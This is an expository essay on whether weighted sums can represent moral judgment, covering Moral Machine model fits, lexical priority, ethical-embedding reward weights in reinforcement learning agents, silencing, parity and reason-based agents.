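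Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) repeated this process several times in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, a larger study of 15,226,477 decisions. They looked for dilemmas where the weighted sum and the network disagreed, worked out what those dilemmas had in common, and added a feature for it.

The weighted sum was compared with the network because its largest disagreements with the data were often noise. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people were recorded as choosing to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% chose to kill the humans, so the 99.4% figure was probably an error.

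| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| Weights on characters | 71.9% |
| Characters and penalties | 75.6% |
| With six kinds of contrast added | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts, such as doctors against others | 76.4% |
| With combinations of two features | 76.4% |
| With combinations of three features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

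The final model is still a weighted sum, but many of its features are combinations. One applies only when the car is heading towards humans who are crossing illegally and the alternative is to hit animals.

Agrawal and colleagues ran new experiments to test three of the patterns they had found, and registered their predictions in advance. In the first pattern, the weighted sum needed a general preference for humans over animals, which made it overestimate how often people would save criminals. When participants chose between saving a human and a dog, they saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than they saved other men, and the difference was statistically significant in all 18 comparisons.

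Another pattern violates the rule that features on which two options score the same don't affect the choice. Participants chose whether to save a child or an old person, or chose between the same two with an adult added to each side. In a weighted sum, the two adults cancel. Participants treated the two versions alike in most comparisons where the child was crossing legally or there was no signal. But when the child's side was crossing illegally, adding the adults made participants less willing to save that side. Three of the four differences the researchers predicted were significant. These results suggest that people excuse a child who breaks the rules alone but not a group that includes a responsible adult.

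The last pattern concerned crossings without a signal. When the car was heading towards a woman or an athlete, whom participants tended to favour, the lack of a signal had about half the effect of crossing illegally. When the car was heading towards a man or a large person, participants treated it almost like an illegal crossing. All eight comparisons matched the researchers' predictions. They suggest that people resolve the doubt about who is at fault in favour of the person they already want to save.

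These experiments are stronger evidence for the combined features than the improved fit is, because new participants could have answered differently. The interactions were real, but they added little to overall accuracy. The best weighted sum without them was right about 75.6% of the time, and even predicting the most common answer to each dilemma was right only 80.4% of the time on the data used to find those answers. Much of the remaining error comes from disagreement between respondents, which no single set of weights can predict.

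The small improvement may not carry over to other moral choices. The Moral Machine's scenarios never differed in whether anyone had agreed to take the risk, so its data could not have shown an interaction like the one between cutting and consent.

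## Absolute duties and values that resist trading

Suppose you believe that nobody should ever lie to make people feel better. In a weighted sum, a lie subtracts some finite amount W from the total. If each person it comforts adds 1, a lie that comforts n people scores n − W. Silence scores 0, so the lie scores higher whenever n is greater than W. If W is 1,000, comforting 1,001 people justifies the lie. Raising W increases the number of people needed, but a large enough number always justifies the lie.

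The same is true of any harm with a finite weight. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, point out that if an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, then ten injuries are as bad as one death, which they think conflicts with intuition. Risks can be traded too, since a 1% chance of killing someone counts as −1, a tenth as bad as certainly injuring them.

### Lexical priority

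People who reject all such trades may give one value *lexical priority* over another. They compare options on the higher value first and use the lower value only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. If honesty has lexical priority over comfort, a reply that scores 6 on honesty and 0 on comfort beats one that scores 5.9 on honesty and 10, or even a million, on comfort.

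A large weight can sometimes produce the same ranking as putting honesty strictly before comfort. If both take only whole-number scores from 0 to 10, then 11 × honesty + comfort works, because each point of honesty adds 11 and comfort can add at most 10. If honesty is scored in tenths of a point, its weight has to be above 100, and if it is scored in hundredths, above 1,000. If honesty is scored on a continuous scale, no weight is large enough.

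The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no other formula works on a continuous scale either. No function can give every pair of scores a number so that pairs that rank higher lexically always get higher numbers.

1. For every honesty level x, the pair (x, 10) ranks above (x, 0), so V(x, 10) is greater than V(x, 0). This leaves a gap between the two numbers.
2. If y is a higher honesty level than x, then (y, 0) ranks above (x, 10), so the whole gap for y lies above the gap for x. No two gaps overlap.
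3. Every gap contains at least one fraction. If we pick one from each gap, every honesty level gets a fraction of its own.
4. We can number all the fractions first, second, third and so on, but Georg Cantor proved that nobody can number all the points on a continuous scale this way. There are too few fractions to go round, so V can't exist.

A person can still have lexical priorities, since it is easy to compare options on one score first and use a second only to break ties. But exact ties hardly ever occur on a continuous scale. Someone who ranked comfort second would in practice ignore it, much as Lubbers's text-game agent with a moral weight of 100,000 rarely had reason to pursue the game.

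Whether a feature can represent an absolute duty also depends on whose acts it counts. If one lie by Ana would prevent five lies by other people, a lexical priority on reducing the number of lies favours her lie, while an absolute duty not to lie forbids it. To represent the duty, the feature would have to count only the lies that Ana tells now.

### Finite weights that guarantee compliance

In a limited environment, a lie can comfort only so many people. If that limit is 100, any weight above 100 rules the lie out. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) turn this observation into a general method called *ethical embedding* in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*.

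Their agent has an individual reward for doing its task and an ethical reward, which is −1 for each violation of a norm and up to 1 for a praiseworthy act. An ethical policy never violates a norm and earns as much praise as possible. The method fixes the weight on the individual reward at 1 and looks for the smallest weight on the ethical reward at which every optimal policy is ethical and does the task as well as an ethical policy can.

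In the paper's example, garbage blocks an agent's way to work. The agent can throw it aside, which may hit a pedestrian, or take it to a bin, which is slower. The agent gets a reward of 20 for arriving at work and −1 for each step before that. A norm forbids hitting the pedestrian, and using the bin earns a reward of 1. The table shows the expected discounted totals for the three policies that are each best under some weight.

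| Policy | Individual total | Ethical total | Ethical weights at which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | Below 5.2 |
| Avoid hitting the pedestrian | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Take the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | Above 7 |

Changing from the second policy to the third loses 0.84 on the task and gains 0.12 on ethics, so the change raises the weighted sum only if the ethical weight is above 0.84/0.12 = 7. With a weight of 7.1, an agent learned by trial and error to take the garbage to the bin.

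The general proof uses the same division. Let V₀ be a policy's individual total and Vₑ its ethical total, and let an asterisk mark the totals of the best ethical policy. An unethical policy π loses to that policy whenever the ethical weight is greater than

(V₀(π) − V₀*) / (Vₑ* − Vₑ(π))

which is what π gains on the task divided by what it loses on ethics. With finitely many states and actions, we need to check only finitely many policies, so one of these quotients is the largest. Any weight above it makes every optimal policy ethical.

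The proof assumes that an ethical policy exists. If every route to work involved hitting someone, no weight could prevent the violation. The assumption also requires that the same policy both avoid all violations and earn the most praise. Suppose an agent can earn praise only by violating a norm once, which then allows it to perform three praiseworthy acts. The violation counts as −1 and the acts as +3, so violating the norm raises the ethical total by 2, and a larger ethical weight strengthens the agent's incentive to do it.

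*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses the same result but uses a logic program to determine what counts as a violation. In one experiment, the video-game character Pac-Man has a duty of benevolence. Under the rules, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The program infers that Pac-Man must not eat the ghost, even though eating it is worth 200 points, and penalises him if he does.

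Neufeld describes the method as effective whatever the size of the penalty, which is true only when the norms are considered alone, because doubling the penalty then leaves the policies in the same order. Once we add the penalty to the game score, doubling it has the same effect as doubling its weight, so the product of penalty and weight still has to be large enough.

The guarantee also covers only optimal policies, and training may not find one. In a small maze with one ghost, an ordinary agent ate 0.85 ghosts per game and an agent with the weighted penalty still ate 0.14. When Neufeld added a filter that blocks forbidden moves, the penalized agent ate one ghost in 1,000 games, by accident.

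Neufeld also trained an agent with lexical priorities, which minimised violations first and pursued points second. In the small maze, it behaved exactly like the weighted agent. In a larger maze, where two ghosts could trap Pac-Man and force him to eat one, the lexical agent stayed at its starting position, where it could not violate the norm. The weighted agent played on, because its finite weight let it risk a few violations. It won 92% of its games there and ate about 0.03 ghosts per game, compared with 1.67 for an ordinary agent.

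### Stakes larger than the designer assumed

Suppose the agent with the garbage is on its way to something ten times as important, so all its individual rewards are ten times larger. The threshold rises from 7 to 70. With the old weight of 7.1, throwing the garbage aside is worth 46.7 − 3.55 = 43.15 and using the bin is worth 5.9 + 1.7 = 7.6. The agent throws the garbage and risks hitting the pedestrian, although its weights are the same as when it behaved well. Similarly, a weight of 101 on lying prevents every lie to an audience of 100 but permits one to an audience of 1,000.

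The required weight also rises when a violation becomes less likely. If a shortcut gains 5 points and has a 10% chance of violating a norm, the weight has to be above 50 to deter the agent, or above 500 if the chance is 1%. A designer therefore needs to know the smallest risk the agent could take as well as the largest reward it could gain.

Small changes to a scenario can change how much weight a duty needs. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) calculates ethical weights for a simulated delivery robot that must not push people off a bridge and should rescue anyone who falls into the water. If the robot always started from the same place, a weight of 0.53 was enough. If it could start anywhere, the weight had to be 3.56, because a robot one step from its destination needs a stronger incentive to turn back for a rescue.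 In another version, moving the place where someone falls in raised the required weight from 1.95 to 2.2.

A designer could allow for such changes by choosing a weight far above the calculated minimum. This works as long as the agent can avoid every violation. If every useful action carries a small risk of a violation, a very large weight will make the agent as inactive as the lexical Pac-Man.

### Silenced considerations

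All these methods treat the benefit of a forbidden act as a reason that something else overrides. On McDowell's account of *silencing*, by contrast, the $50 Joan could earn by betraying a friend gives her no reason at all to do it. He uses silencing to explain Aristotle's distinction between virtue and self-control. A weighted sum with a large weight on loyalty describes a self-controlled person, who feels the pull of the money and resists it, whereas a virtuous person feels no pull.

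Lexical priority doesn't capture silencing either. Suppose Joan can't avoid betraying one of two friends, the betrayals are equally bad, and only one pays $50. If loyalty has lexical priority over money, the paid betrayal ranks higher because the two tie on loyalty. But if the betrayal silences the money, she has no reason to prefer the paid one.

We can write silencing as an interaction between loyalty and money:

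V = m × (1 − b) − L × b

where m is the value of the money, L is the cost of betrayal, and b is 1 if Joan betrays her friend and 0 if she doesn't. Betrayal is worth −L whatever the payment, and refusing is worth 0, so she refuses every offer even if L is small. Silencing therefore produces an absolute refusal without an infinite weight. However, it does so only for considerations inside the brackets. If betraying the friend would also save lives, and lives still count, then enough lives will outweigh L. We would need to know which considerations a betrayal silences, and McDowell denies that any set of rules could tell us, because he thinks nobody can write down what a virtuous person knows.

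Another difficulty is Aristotle's remark that death is especially painful for a brave person with a good life, because they know how much they are losing. This sounds as if the loss still counts but is outweighed. McDowell's defenders can reply that a person may grieve for a loss without having any reason to avoid it by running away. If so, the difference between silencing and outweighing may never show in what people choose. Joan's refusal of $50, for example, is compatible with a large weight on loyalty, lexical priority or silencing.

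### The small-improvement argument

Lexical priority and weighted sums both imply that, for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argue that some pairs fit neither description. Suppose Kira could become a surgeon or a cellist, and after long thought judges neither career better than the other. She then learns of a second surgical post, identical to the first except that she would help slightly more patients.

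1. Neither the first surgical post nor the career as a cellist is better than the other.
2. The second surgical post is better than the first.
3. The second surgical post is not better than the career as a cellist.
4. If the first post and the career as a cellist were equally good, anything better than the first post would also be better than the career as a cellist.
5. By steps 2 to 4, the first post and the career as a cellist are not equally good. By step 1, neither is better.

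Most critics attack the judgments about the careers. Perhaps one career is better and Kira can't tell which, in which case step 1 or step 3 is false. Chang replies with cases where ignorance is less plausible. Someone who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find neither tastier, and still find neither tastier when the coffee becomes slightly more fragrant. It is hard to see what fact about her own taste she is missing. John Broome instead explains such cases by arguing that "better than" is vague, so it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that one option is better.

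Raz concludes that the options are incomparable, and that reason leaves the person free to choose either. Chang thinks they are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Her argument starts with a hopeless painter, who was clearly less creative than Mozart, and moves through a series of slightly better painters to Michelangelo. If a small improvement can't make two comparable artists incomparable, then Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, even if neither was more creative and they were not equally creative. The weak point is the assumption about small improvements, since many small steps can also lead from a clear case of baldness to a clear case of a full head of hair.

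### Sets of weights

A defender of weighted sums can model Kira with a set of weight vectors instead of one. She prefers one option to another only if it has the higher total under every vector in the set. Isaac Levi defended a similar view in *Hard Choices* (1986).

Suppose the features are service to others and artistic expression, and that surgery scores (8, 2) and the cello (2, 8). If Kira's weight on service can be anything from 0.45 to 0.55, surgery's lead over the cello ranges from −0.6 to 0.6, so she prefers neither. The second surgical post, at (8.5, 2), beats the first under every weight in the set, but its lead over the cello still ranges from about −0.4 to 0.9. These are the judgments in the small-improvement argument. With a larger improvement, to (10, 2), a surgical post beats the cello under every weight, by at least 0.3.

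Kira's range of weights means something different from Gus's. Gus had a single honesty weight, and observing more of his choices would have narrowed the range, whereas Kira's range would remain even if we knew everything about her.

The set doesn't determine her choice when no option is best under all the weights. One rule permits any option that is best under at least one weight. Another permits any option that no single alternative beats under every weight. The rules differ over the clumsy hedge at (4, 4). With honesty weights from 0.3 to 0.7, the hedge beats frankness under some weights and praise under others, so the second rule permits it. The hedge is never best, so the first rule forbids it.

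Either rule could let Kira make herself worse off over several choices. She could give up the second surgical post for the cello, and then the cello for the first surgical post. Both rules permit each exchange, but she ends up with a post that is worse by all her weights than the one she gave up. She can avoid this by taking into account what she has already turned down, but then her choice no longer depends only on her present options.

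Chang would also object that this model leaves out parity. Each vector in the set ranks one career above the other or ranks them equally, so the model represents disagreement among rankings but has no separate relation for options on a par. The set also can't make a duty absolute if every vector in it has finite weights.

### Agents that act on reasons

Dargasz proposes a delivery robot that derives its duties from reasons, using the philosopher John Horty's logic of default rules. Under one rule, a person on a bridge is a reason not to push them off, and under another, a person in the water is a reason to rescue them. When the robot can't do both, it follows a ranking of the rules. A "moral judge", which was a program in the experiments but could be a group of people, points out reasons that the robot has missed or ranked wrongly. Separate neural networks determine how the robot carries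 out a rescue or avoids a push.

Dargasz taught a robot to rank rescue first and compared it with one trained by ethical embedding. In one simulation, each robot made 1,000 deliveries.

| Robot | Deliveries on which someone needed rescue | Rescues | People pushed off the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on ranked reasons | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| Maximises a weighted sum | 874 | 874 | 0 |

The reason-based robot pushed someone only when its two duties conflicted. The weighted robot had learned that it could wait a moment for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. Dargasz argues that this is a weakness, because the delay was safe only in that simulation. The weighted robot had also learned where someone would fall in and waited there beforehand, which explains why it had more people to rescue.

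The ranking carried over without retraining to a version in which drowning was a matter of chance. But when Dargasz raised the chance of drowning from 10% to 30% per step, the robot's successful rescues fell from 761 to 413 in 1,000 attempts, and it still pushed someone off the bridge in 450 of those attempts. The robot had no way to take into account that a rescue might have become too unlikely to justify the push.

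The robot can give a specific reason for an act, and the judge can correct one rule without recalculating every trade-off. Its ranking also holds however large the stakes, which no finite weight can guarantee. But the robot ignores probabilities and amounts. Dargasz worries that a reward-based agent might switch its priorities when the chance of drowning moves from 10% to 11%. However, any agent that takes probability into account has to switch at some point, and one that never switches will treat a hopeless rescue like a certain one. Dargasz acknowledges this limitation and suggests adding expected outcomes to the reasons.

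### The vocabulary of moral theory

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask which moral concepts a reward can represent, rather than proposing a new agent. They draw on metanormative theory, which studies what morality has in common with other standards, such as self-interest. Their main distinction is between an overall verdict, such as "right", and the individual reasons that contribute to it.

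Knoks and Slavkovik use an example from Peter Singer in which you break a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child. Saving the child is right overall, but the promise is still a reason, and it explains why you feel you owe the friend an apology. A single reward for the rescue cannot represent this, because it records only one respect in which an act can be good or bad. This objection has less force against a weighted sum of features, which lists the broken promise separately even when the child's life outweighs it. Knoks and Slavkovik also doubt that different kinds of reasons can always be added like numbers, and that objection applies to the weighted sum too.

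They prefer designs with several moral rewards, such as a later one by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that ranks the rewards lexically. But they object that its ranking is the same in every situation, whereas a promise might matter more than a child's welfare when the child has little to lose. Dargasz's robot has the same limitation. A weighted sum handles this case better, because a serious promise can outweigh a small benefit to the child without any change in the weights.

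A weighted sum most clearly lacks a concept of permissibility. Suppose Ana gives $100 to charity when giving $200 would have had a higher total. The model can represent her choice only as a failure to choose the best option, while many people would say that the smaller gift was permissible and the larger one admirable. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues recognise this distinction by separating norms from praiseworthy acts, but then define ethical behaviour as earning the most praise possible, which makes admirable acts compulsory. A cut-off above which any option is permissible would restore the distinction, though the weights don't determine where it should be.

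Knoks and Slavkovik's categories make such gaps easier to identify, but they don't tell us how to choose. An engineer who accepted the whole analysis would still have to decide how much weight to give a promise relative to a child's welfare, or which of them comes first.
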